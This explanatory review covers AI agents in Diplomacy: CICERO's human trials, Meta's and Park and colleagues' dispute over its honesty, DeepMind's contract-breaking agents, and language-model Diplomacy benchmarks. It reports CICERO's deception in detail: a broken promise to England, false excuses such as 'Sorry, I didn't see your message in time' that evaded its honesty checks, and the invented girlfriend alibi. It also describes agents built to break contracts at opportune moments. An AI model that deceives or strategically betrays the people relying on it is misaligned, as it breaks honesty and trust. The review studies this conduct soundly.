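Unlike the league's players, these knew from the start that they would face a bot. They entered their planned orders before each round of talks and guessed which opponents were bots. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false.

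The games produced 27,665 messages. CICERO sent about 205 per seat, roughly twice as many as the people did.

### Turning messages into moves

The researchers compared messages with orders using a formal notation based on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which reduces a sentence to its main concepts and the links between them. For example, "I'm moving to Brest" becomes a move with the speaker as the mover and Brest as the destination. The notation can leave the unit blank, which is useful because players often don't name it.

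The researchers trained a language model to translate messages into this notation, using the human messages that their annotators had translated. They scored the model by how closely its output matched the annotators', with 100 for a perfect match. A model trained only on general English scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. It reached 66.6 after they gave the model each message's sender and recipient and replaced pronouns and some abbreviations with full names.

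The model still made many mistakes. In one conversation, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The model translated this as a promise to move to Serbia. Italy made no such move, so the program that looks for broken commitments wrongly reported one.

### What counts as persuasion

Suppose player i sends player j a message about a move a. Let Pⱼ be the orders that j planned before the talks, and let Fᵢ and Fⱼ be the two players' final orders. The definitions are then:

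broken commitment: i tells j that i will make move a, and a is not in Fᵢ

persuasion: i suggests that j make move a, a is not in Pⱼ, and a is in Fⱼ

Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counts as a commitment.

Suppose Italy asks Austria's army in Serbia to support its attack on Bulgaria, and Austria had planned to hold. If Austria then orders the support, this counts as persuasion by Italy, even if Austria changed its orders for another reason, such as a similar request from Russia. If Austria agrees but still holds, it has broken a commitment. If Austria had already planned the support, Italy gets no credit, even if Italy's message kept Austria from changing its mind.

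When experts checked a sample of messages, the program's precision for persuasion was 81% and its recall was 72%. For broken commitments, its precision was only 51%.

### Who won

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but a win by any copy of CICERO counted, and copies held 59% of the seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, the copies would have won about 14 games, and they would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time. On average, a CICERO seat won about 20% of the time and a human seat about 6%.

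CICERO also finished with more supply centers on average with every country.

| Country | People's average centers | CICERO's average centers |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Some of these averages rest on very few games. People played France 14 times but England only five times.

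Meta's team had hidden CICERO's identity in the league partly because people might join forces against a known bot. These games are a weak test of whether people would do that, because people were usually in the minority. Playing alongside copies of itself may also have helped CICERO, since its planner can presumably predict them better than it can predict people.

### Who persuaded whom

The table shows how often each kind of message persuaded, misled or aroused suspicion. People and CICERO each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages.

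| Sender and recipient | Attempts that persuaded | Messages recipient suspected | Messages sender marked as lies | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 14.4% | – | 0.76% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | – | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | – | – | 0.57% |

People were about twice as likely as CICERO to succeed when they tried to persuade another person, but CICERO tried more often. Based on the number of messages, CICERO made roughly 560 attempts to persuade people and succeeded about 60 times, while people made roughly 180 attempts to persuade each other and succeeded about 40 times. Allowing for the larger number of bots, a copy of CICERO changed a given person's orders about 0.22 times per game, nearly as often as another person did (about 0.27), though it needed many more messages.

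Some of those extra messages were probably repeated requests. A player who asks three times for the same support makes three attempts but can change the order only once, so sending more messages can lower the success rate without lowering the number of successes.

CICERO's design also puts it at a disadvantage on this measure, because it asks only for moves that it already considers fairly likely and so must often request something that the recipient was planning to do anyway. Such requests can be good coordination, but the formula never counts them as persuasion. If the researchers counted them as attempts, they lowered CICERO's success rate further. The lower rate is therefore good evidence that a smaller share of CICERO's requests changed the recipient's plans, but weaker evidence that CICERO is bad at arranging cooperation.

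### How much distrust explains

Players may also have rejected some of CICERO's suggestions because they came from a bot. Nothing in CICERO's design makes it distrust bots, so the results with CICERO as the recipient offer a rough check. People persuaded it in 8.6% of attempts and other copies of CICERO did so in 7.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap is large only when the recipient is a person, as one would expect if distrust mattered.

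But the small gap could simply mean that CICERO is hard for anyone to persuade. It gives messages little weight when choosing its moves, so even a very persuasive player might have done little better than a clumsy one.

Experiments with simpler games suggest that people sometimes cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine. *Human-Machine Interactions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which bots won more cooperation while posing as people than after revealing what they were. But *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which studied a repeated game where each player is tempted to take advantage of the other, found that once players could talk, people cooperated with a known AI at least as much as with a person.

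People's willingness to cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with partners they knew to be machines. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people, but less with selfish agents or agents that always cooperated. Distrust of bots could therefore plausibly explain part of CICERO's disadvantage, but CICERO could also have lost people's trust through what it wrote and did.

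Wongkamjan and colleagues had the data to compare CICERO's success with players who had identified it and with players who still took it for a person. This comparison could have helped separate these explanations, but their paper does not report it.

### Suspicion and broken promises

Players were twice as likely to suspect a message from CICERO as one from another player, although CICERO seems to have broken fewer commitments. They may still have been right about some messages, and some may have had other reasons for suspicion, such as a message that made no sense or a sudden silence, which a count of broken commitments does not include. Markus Zijlstra, the expert who helped develop CICERO, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that it would often stop writing to a player once it had chosen a move that player would dislike.

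The low rate of broken commitments is uncertain. The experts confirmed only 20 of the 39 broken commitments that the program flagged in their sample. At that rate, CICERO would have broken about 27 of the 53 commitments to people that the program reported as broken.

If false alarms were equally common in everyone's messages, removing them would make CICERO look even better compared with people. But the program often misread complicated sentences, and people may have written more of those, so their messages may have drawn more false alarms. The experts' published totals don't show whether this happened, because they combine messages from people and CICERO.

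Jonathan May, one of the paper's authors, was much harsher about CICERO's messages in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024): "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." He added that the messages did not reflect what CICERO was doing. If he meant explicit promises about moves, this is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken commitments. It is more plausible if he meant talk about alliances and long-term plans, which the program did not check.

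### The lies people told

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to CICERO and 45 to other people. That is 5.3% of the messages they sent to CICERO and 2.0% of those they sent to other people, so they were a little under three times as likely to lie in a message to CICERO. The paper's own figures, 3.7% and 0.6%, are shares of all the messages people sent. They differ by a factor of six partly because people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other.

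Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they thought it would not hold a grudge. This belief was largely correct, because CICERO's planner ignored the long-term effects of a broken promise. *The art of compensation* also cites earlier research in which people cheated machines more than they cheated other people. But players may have been at war with CICERO more often, and they had more reason to lie to enemies than to allies.

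People caught five lies in each other's messages. The paper reports these as 0.2%, which is their share of all messages between people, not of the 45 lies.

Marked lies and broken commitments were also mostly different messages. Of 1,611 sampled messages from people, the senders marked 75 as lies and experts labeled 16 as lies, but only three messages were in both groups. In one case, Germany asked to keep Burgundy clear, and the person playing France answered, "Yes, we can do that." France marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. France may have changed its plans in between.

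### Spotting the bot

Players' guesses about which opponents were bots had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. Players meeting CICERO for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know that bots might be playing.

An F-score of 0.81 is only slightly better than a player would get by labeling every opponent a bot. About two thirds of each player's opponents were bots, so this strategy would identify all the bots with a precision of about two thirds, for an F-score of about 0.79. The score after the first turn was close to what random guessing would give. Some of the later improvement may have come from players realizing how many bots there were, especially if they had played in earlier games.

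The players were also not very confident that they could identify the AIs. In a survey after the games, players agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" in 29% of the 42 responses and disagreed in 33%. Other answers were clearly unfavorable to CICERO.

| Survey statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 14% | 52% |
| I was able to make plans with other players | 33% | 31% |
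| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 29% | 52% |
| Human players communicated transparently | 45% | 21% |
| AI players communicated transparently | 17% | 38% |

The rest gave neutral answers. People who knew they were judging a bot may have been harsher on it, but many evidently found CICERO hard to plan with. This is compatible with the league's players not noticing the bot, since they had half as long to talk each turn and no reason to look for one.

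### Whether CICERO needed to talk

The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how much it contributes. They ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The three senders used ordinary CICERO messages in 60 games. In another 60, they could send only messages about game actions that the AMR program could interpret. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old human games, matched by year and by the countries of the sender and recipient.

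The researchers then estimated how the country and the type of message affected the final number of centers. Messages about game actions, the best type, added 0.2 centers compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers (interval 2.0 to 3.6).

The experiment found no clear benefit from sensible messages over random ones, but could not rule out a moderate benefit. The effect could easily be zero, but it could also be as large as 0.9 centers, almost a fifth of the average player's total. The paper describes the effect of the country as 14 times larger, but this ratio means little when the smaller effect could be zero.

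Random messages are also different from silence. In Meta's simulations, a silent CICERO scored clearly less than an equal share against ordinary copies of itself, so talking seems to have helped. CICERO, like the imitation agents in Meta's tests, may respond partly to the fact that someone is writing and not only to what they write. If so, random messages could provide much of the same benefit as real ones.

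The ablation doesn't show how people respond to CICERO's messages, because it involved no people. A person would quickly notice that an ally was sending random messages. In human games, Li and colleagues found that eventual winners used more negotiation tactics than losers who held the same number of centers. Better players may both talk and move better, so the tactics may not have caused the wins, but the finding is still a reason not to apply the ablation's result to people.

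Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a more useful test, in which CICERO would play five to ten more games against people but could send only messages about moves. If it won just as often, its other messages would probably matter little. The test would not show whether CICERO could win without sending any messages.

### CICERO's messages as advice

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran 12 more games in the same format with 41 players. On each turn, a program randomly gave each player advice about moves, advice about messages, both or neither. The advice showed what CICERO would have done or written in the player's place, and the player could choose to use it.

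| Players | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These figures understate how much players used CICERO's suggested messages, because many players rewrote them. For example, CICERO suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player wrote, "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" Players said the suggestions were useful for quick, simple messages but often did not fit their alliances or more complicated plans.

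In one game, Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. CICERO suggested making excuses to Russia, including "I thought you were lying". Italy's player ignored this and asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept Warsaw.

Players who received only message advice gained fewer centers than average, while those who received both message and move advice gained the most. Message advice may therefore have helped mainly when players could also see the matching moves. CICERO writes its messages to fit particular moves, so a message could easily mislead a player who planned different ones.

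The low acceptance rates are, on their own, weak evidence that CICERO's messages were bad. Experienced players also rejected nearly 94% of its suggested moves, yet copies of CICERO that chose their own moves won eight of the 12 games.

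## Whether CICERO kept its word

In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, CICERO seems to have broken fewer commitments than people did, but people suspected its messages twice as often. Its honesty was already in dispute. Bakhtin and colleagues had written in 2022 that they controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further on Twitter, writing that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and adding that "sometimes it changes its mind…", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

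Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) rejected both descriptions in *AI Deception* and called CICERO "an expert liar". Peter Park told Courthouse News that it seemed very suspicious for a program to finish in the top 10% at Diplomacy while being largely honest, so the group went through the game transcripts Meta had published.

"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions of its own. The paper also treats a commitment as honest only if the player means it when making it and then acts on it.

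### The examples

The main example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. Park and colleagues first wrote, in their 2023 preprint, that CICERO promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. In the version published in 2024, they changed this to a promise to support England's move from the North Sea into Belgium. The table follows the published version and adds, for each step, a plan that would have made CICERO's behavior sincere at that moment.

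| Step | What CICERO did as France | A plan that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreed with Germany on a "Sealion", a joint attack on England, with an invasion of the North Sea | Help Germany into the North Sea |
| 2 | Promised England support from the North Sea to Belgium | Give that support, which would also empty the North Sea for Germany |
| 3 | Told Germany that England thought it had French support | Probably to withhold the support |
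| 4 | Attacked England in Belgium | Attack Belgium |

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because CICERO made its deal with England only after it had planned with Germany to betray England.

The order of the messages shows that CICERO was working against England when it made the promise, but not that it already planned to break it. Supporting England into Belgium would have helped Germany too, so one set of French orders could have matched both conversations until step 3. The message to Germany in step 3 is stronger evidence, since it is hard to see why anyone would write it while still planning to give the support. But CICERO could have dropped the support between steps 2 and 3, so even that message doesn't settle what it intended when it made the promise.

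The second example, from the same game, is a plainer betrayal. CICERO agreed with England to keep an area demilitarized, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. It won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

In another game CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, CICERO answered, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me." This answer is poor evidence of CICERO's motive. CICERO's intents contained only moves, so the dialogue model had to generate the explanation itself, and it had learned to do so from people explaining their own betrayals.

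In the last example, CICERO made a false claim about itself rather than its orders. Its servers went down for ten minutes, and when it came back a player asked where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Meta's filters blocked some phrases of this kind, but comparing this reply with any plan of moves could not have shown that it was false.

Park and colleagues describe two further cases of premeditated deception in their supplement. Some of their examples were first found by others. A Cambridge researcher had already noted the attack on Russia, and a Meta researcher had posted the girlfriend message on social media. Park and colleagues chose the examples because they looked deceptive, so they can't be used to estimate how common deception was. They make "never" look careless, but they can't refute "largely", which is a claim about frequency. The low rate of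 broken commitments in the later games is some evidence for Meta's side on that claim.

### Meta's reply

In a statement carried by FinTech Weekly, a Meta spokesperson replied that CICERO was "purely a research project", that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research. The spokesperson addressed the consequences but did not dispute the examples.

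Park's group had already addressed that kind of answer in a 2023 article in The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*. They called it "short-sighted" to treat game-playing programs as benign, because capabilities developed for games can still contribute to deceptive products. They also thought a game about world domination was probably a bad choice for testing whether AI can learn to collaborate with people.

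Brown and colleagues at Meta had conceded part of this in the supplement to the CICERO paper. They warned that an agent might learn to nudge people toward its own objectives, and gave defrauding someone of money as a possible misuse. They considered the danger in CICERO's case limited to plans in a board game.

### Sincere when sent

The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Meta's team measured honesty by whether each message matched the orders CICERO planned when it sent the message. Park's group also looked at what happened at the end of the turn. An agent can do well on the first test, which measures sincerity, but badly on the second, which measures reliability.

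CICERO's design made it easy for the system to break its word, because it planned again after every message and, when it chose its final orders, gave very little weight to what it had said earlier.

CICERO also had many chances to change its plan, and even a small chance of dropping a promise each time adds up over a busy turn. It exchanged an average of 292 messages per game, and a game that stopped in 1908 had at most 16 turns with negotiation, which makes about 18 messages per turn. Suppose CICERO makes a promise halfway through a turn, nine more messages follow, and each new plan has a 2% chance of dropping the promised order for good. The chance that the promise survives is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. CICERO would then break about one promise in six, even if every promise was sincere when written. The 2% is invented, and the real figure may well be lower.

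*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reading to the North Sea example. CICERO could have revised its plan after each message, so that every message was true to its plan when sent. Even the remark to Germany would then only describe a belief that England still held from an earlier plan. The post describes this reading as technically possible but an absurd way to think about deception. It argues for judging CICERO by whether its messages and moves together look strategically deceptive and leave another player worse off.

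The post compares two prospective housemates. One signs a lease elsewhere and lets you keep believing you will live together. The other signs a lease with you, then gets a dream job in another town and backs out. Most people would forgive the second more readily, especially if they heard the news at once. CICERO might have reached its decision as the second housemate did, but no rule required it to warn anyone still relying on an old promise.

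A third explanation is that some messages contradicted CICERO's plans by mistake. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this happened occasionally, and in testing, the check for such contradictions missed about a third of them. The promise to England could have been one of those. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for anyone trying to fix CICERO, because better filters would catch a contradictory message but would do nothing about a promise that was sincere at the time.

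### Silence and excuses

When CICERO changed its plan, an old promise could stand uncorrected, because its value filter tended to block messages telling the other player about an attack and its intent check tended to block false denials.

Markus Zijlstra describes the result in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. When CICERO planned to betray someone, its candidate messages were honest about this, so the value filter rejected them all and CICERO sent nothing. The same sometimes happened after an ally rejected a plan CICERO strongly favored and proposed a worse one instead.

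Zijlstra's account doesn't quite fit the design that Brown and colleagues published, in which the value filter dropped only the three worst of eight candidate messages and so could not have silenced CICERO by itself. Perhaps the other filters removed the rest, or Zijlstra was remembering a different version. Either way, a player who had received a promise and then heard nothing would have had a false belief, even though CICERO had written nothing false to that player since the promise.

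CICERO's messages afterwards were less innocent. According to Zijlstra, it quite often opened the next round of talks with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from human games, where people often write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless CICERO used it repeatedly on the same player. Many players accepted the move as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, with CICERO in a much better position than before.

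This excuse is arguably a better example of deception than the claim about a girlfriend, because it was a recurring falsehood that helped CICERO keep allies it had just let down. It also escaped the honesty controls completely, because they compared messages with planned orders and the excuse was about why CICERO had given its previous orders. The behavior could arise without anyone at Meta designing it, since the dialogue model copied a human habit and nothing in the system checked it.

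### Honesty as a strategy

The experts on the project had a practical reason to want CICERO to be honest. Zijlstra says that lying in Diplomacy works only when done sparingly, since each lie makes the other player less likely to trust you later. Meta's project page, *AI GAMEPLAY*, includes a video titled "Using honesty as a tactic", in which Andrew Goff and Adam Lerer discuss honesty as one of CICERO's strengths.

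This advice leaves room for a few lies. The LessWrong post quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, as saying that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless". It then argues that CICERO's mixture of honesty and deceit must be close to the best possible one because CICERO won so much, but CICERO's record shows only that one can win with that mixture. CICERO's planner never compared different amounts of deceit, and it could not estimate how much a lie would hurt CICERO in later turns.

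Measuring how much honesty helps a player requires varying it while keeping everything else the same. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) did this with programs at DeepMind in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, published two weeks after Meta announced CICERO.

### Programs that sign contracts

Kramár and colleagues took agents trained for no-press Diplomacy and let them agree on contracts in a fixed format instead of ordinary language. They tested peace contracts, which bar each side from attacking the other's units or entering its supply centers on the next turn, and contracts that fix every order both players will give. Each agent proposes one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from all those that involve it. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract.

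To find good deals, the agents simulate the next turn many times under different contracts. For contracts that fix every order, they look for the one with the highest value of

(uᵢ − dᵢ) × (uⱼ − dⱼ)

where u is a player's expected result under the contract and d is its expected result without one. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory. Suppose one contract would raise the players' chances of winning by 4 points and 1 point, and another by 2.5 and 2. The products are 4 and 5, so the agents prefer the second contract, although the first has a slightly larger total gain. A lopsided offer would also be likely to lose out to somebody else's.

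At first, the agents had to keep their contracts. When the contracts fixed every order, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. With peace contracts, they won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate.

The researchers then made the contracts breakable and added agents that broke them. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and ignores them when choosing its moves. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will comply and looks for the best move on that assumption. Against agents that always kept their word, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

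CICERO was a little like the Conditional Deviator. It used a conversation mostly to predict what the other player would do, and almost nothing held it to its own side of the deal. Unlike the Conditional Deviator, it allowed for the possibility that its partners would break their promises, and it usually promised only what it already planned to do.

### When punishment makes honesty pay

Kramár and colleagues tested two defenses. One, the Binary Negotiator, refuses all further deals with any player who has broken a contract with it. This greatly reduced Conditional Deviators' advantage, but they could still have an advantage when the game had few Binary Negotiators.

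A Sanctioning Agent also fights back. After player j breaks a contract with it, it chooses its moves for the rest of the game to maximize

Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α sets how much it will sacrifice to hurt the offender. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose one move leaves the punisher with a 20% chance and the offender with 18%, and another leaves them with 17% and 10%. The first scores 0.02 and the second 0.07, so the punisher gives up three points of its own chances to take eight from the offender. With any α below 0.375 it would have let the matter go.

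When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the agents they cheated. The Deviators broke contracts for even slight gains, so the Sanctioning Agents punished them early in the game, when there was plenty of time for the punishment to hurt their chances of winning.

To test a cheat that waits for a better moment, the researchers built a Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers adjusted the two thresholds so that it would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

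| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Peace contracts | Contracts fixing every order |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over each Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The best policy was to be honest almost all the time and break a deal near the end, much as some strong human players do. It won over half the games in which it broke a contract, but it broke contracts when it was already well placed, so the breaches can't account for all of that success. Its overall advantage was tiny. It won 1.7% more often than each opponent, which is a gap of about a quarter of a percentage point if every game has a single winner. The researchers tested several pairs of thresholds in over 40,000 games each, and the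 best of several results tends to look slightly better than it is.

Punishment thus made honesty worthwhile under fairly demanding conditions. Most players had to be willing to punish, and the offender's victims had to be strong enough, with enough of the game left, to do real damage. The agents also used formal contracts, which left no doubt about whether somebody had broken them. People lack that advantage, and a person who punished every broken promise would sometimes punish an ally who had misunderstood the request.

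Hidden usernames and a fixed ending made CICERO's league a poor setting for this kind of discipline. Unlike the Learned Deviator, CICERO could not have responded properly to the threat anyway, because its value function did not depend on promises. It kept most of its promises because it tended to promise what it was about to do.

Punishment also hurts the punisher. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to stable. An agent can do slightly better by leaving the punishing to others or by breaking a few contracts itself, and the more agents do so, the greater the burden of punishing on the rest. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation that follows a player from one game to the next, might keep such a population stable.

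## General language models playing full Diplomacy

DeepMind's contract-signing agents could not use ordinary language, and CICERO could use it only because Meta had trained it on millions of messages from Diplomacy players. By 2025, general language models could play full-press Diplomacy with only written instructions. In these games, a single model reads the board, writes the messages and chooses the orders, so no planner checks that its messages match its moves.

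*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness for full Diplomacy, which is software that turns the game into text for a language model and turns the model's replies into orders. The harness is meant to let even models small enough to run on a personal computer finish a game. The final version of the paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

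### The board as text

Early versions of the harness gave the models more raw game data than they could handle. According to Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, the builders solved this by presenting each position more like a story.

The text describes the territories a player holds one at a time. For a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, it lists the neighboring regions, the closest foreign units and the closest centers Russia does not own, with a path to each. It then lists the fleet's legal moves and the units that could support each one, such as the Turkish fleet in Ankara for a move into the Black Sea. The descriptions may contain errors. The paper's example for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as an unowned supply center, but Tyrolia is not a supply center on the standard map.

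Each turn starts with negotiation, in which all seven models write at the same time, either privately or to everyone. The main experiments had three negotiation rounds per turn. In the builders' first public games, described in Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, each model could send up to five messages per turn.

Each model then writes a private diary entry in which it summarizes the talks, lists the moves it has agreed to make and states whether it intends to make them. It also labels every other player as enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally. Duffy and colleagues warn the model that it will not see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it may forget a promise it leaves out of the diary.

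Finally, the model writes its orders. The prompt lists each unit's legal moves and the support it could give to the player's own units, but not the support it could give to other players' units. The model has to work out those orders and write them in the correct notation. If a reply is invalid or takes longer than 30 seconds, the harness tries again, and if that fails too, it orders the unit to hold.

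### Scores against six copies of a small model

In the benchmark, the model under test always plays France. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, play the other countries. Each model plays 20 games, which stop in 1925 if nobody has won by then. Testing one model cost between $15 and $250.

Duffy and colleagues score each game as follows:

score = last year alive + supply centers + bonus for an early win

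A model that wins gets a bonus equal to the number of years left before 1925. A model that never loses its last center is scored as surviving until 1925. The published scores make sense only if years are counted from 1900, so that 1925 is worth 25 points.

| France's game | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loses its last center in 1910 | 10 + 0 | 10 |
| Survives to 1925 with 3 centers | 25 + 3 | 28 |
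| Survives to 1925 with 12 centers | 25 + 12 | 37 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1917 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 8 | 51 |

A France that keeps only its three starting centers for the whole game therefore gets 28 points, just below the weakest model's average. The next table also gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

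| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
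| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The ± figures are probably 95% confidence intervals, because reading them that way reproduces the p-value the paper gives for the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2. If so, even the gap between first and sixth place could be due to chance. The benchmark clearly separates the top models from the bottom ones but can't rank the top six.

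Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better and that the scores follow general ability fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two columns. One exception is Llama 3.3, which has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve but came sixth, ahead of a Qwen3 model more than three times its size.

A high score here means a model is good at beating Devstral-Small, and CICERO's games against imitation agents showed that success against weak opponents can be misleading. France is also one of the easier countries to play, and Duffy and colleagues acknowledge testing only France.

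CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a table online by June 2026, covers somewhat newer models. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. The lowest of the 15 models, AFM-4.5B, has 31%. CodeSOTA describes these figures only as the best public result for each model on a common scale, so it is unclear what 60% means or how many games it is based on. Five models appear in both tables, in the same order except that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 trade places. This is some evidence that both tables measure something real. But o3, released in April 2025, is within two points of the top, even though the newest models in CodeSOTA's table date from late that year.

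### Getting models to move

The models' most obvious weakness was passivity. Many, especially the small ones, ordered units to hold more than half the time. A player who holds everywhere captures nothing, so Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful prompts and measured how often Mistral Small held with each.

| Prompt | A line from it | Orders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Avoid passive hold moves" | 58.9% |
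| Version 1 | "Support YOUR OWN attacks first" | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards" | 24.1% |

With the third version of the prompt, 66.1% of the model's orders were moves. The moves also succeeded more often, so the model was not simply sending its units against defended territory. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with this prompt and three of ten with the baseline. Ten games is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

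The third prompt also contains the claim that holding gives a player no chance of winning, which is bad advice for anyone defending a center. The advice probably worked because the models were holding so often that almost any push toward attack improved their play. It might help less with a model that already attacks, or against opponents who punish an exposed position.

Duffy and colleagues used the baseline prompts for the benchmark to see how models play with little guidance. But those prompts aren't neutral, because they tell the model to "expand aggressively" and aim for world domination. A model's rank may also depend on the prompt. According to Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (August 2025), aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 from an easy target into a strong player, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without them.

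Duffy and colleagues tested smaller changes by replaying a single turn 30 to 120 times from the same position instead of playing whole games. This method, which they call Critical State Analysis, needs about an eightieth as much text as playing every game to 1930. Devstral-Small played all seven countries, and more of its orders succeeded when the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list, explained support orders with 12 examples, or left out the record of earlier orders.

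Explaining support orders mostly improved the model's ordinary moves and hardly improved its support orders. Leaving out the record of past orders helped because the models tended to be swayed by their own earlier orders, but a player can also use that record to see who attacked whom. Replaying one turn can't show whether lacking this information hurts a model later in the game.

### Whether talking helped

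o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score but got on very differently with their neighbors. Other players usually think less of a country as it grows. o3 kept their goodwill even with a large army, and Kimi-K2 did not. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations were holding it back, because it might be reluctant to take territory from its allies.

To test this, they ran the same benchmark without messages. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) when the models could exchange messages. They read this as a sign that o3 plays better when it has no agreements to respect.

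The evidence for this is weak. One gap is statistically significant and the other is not, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ from each other. They differ by about 2.5 points, and the published p-values imply a standard error of nearly three points for that difference, so talk may have had no effect on o3's lead. Even if talk did affect the lead, Kimi-K2 might have gained from its threats while o3 lost nothing by its friendships.

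A separate experiment measured persuasion directly. Every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve its standing. Different models played Turkey, while Mistral Small played the other countries. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which persuasion method to use and ran 20 trials of each method.

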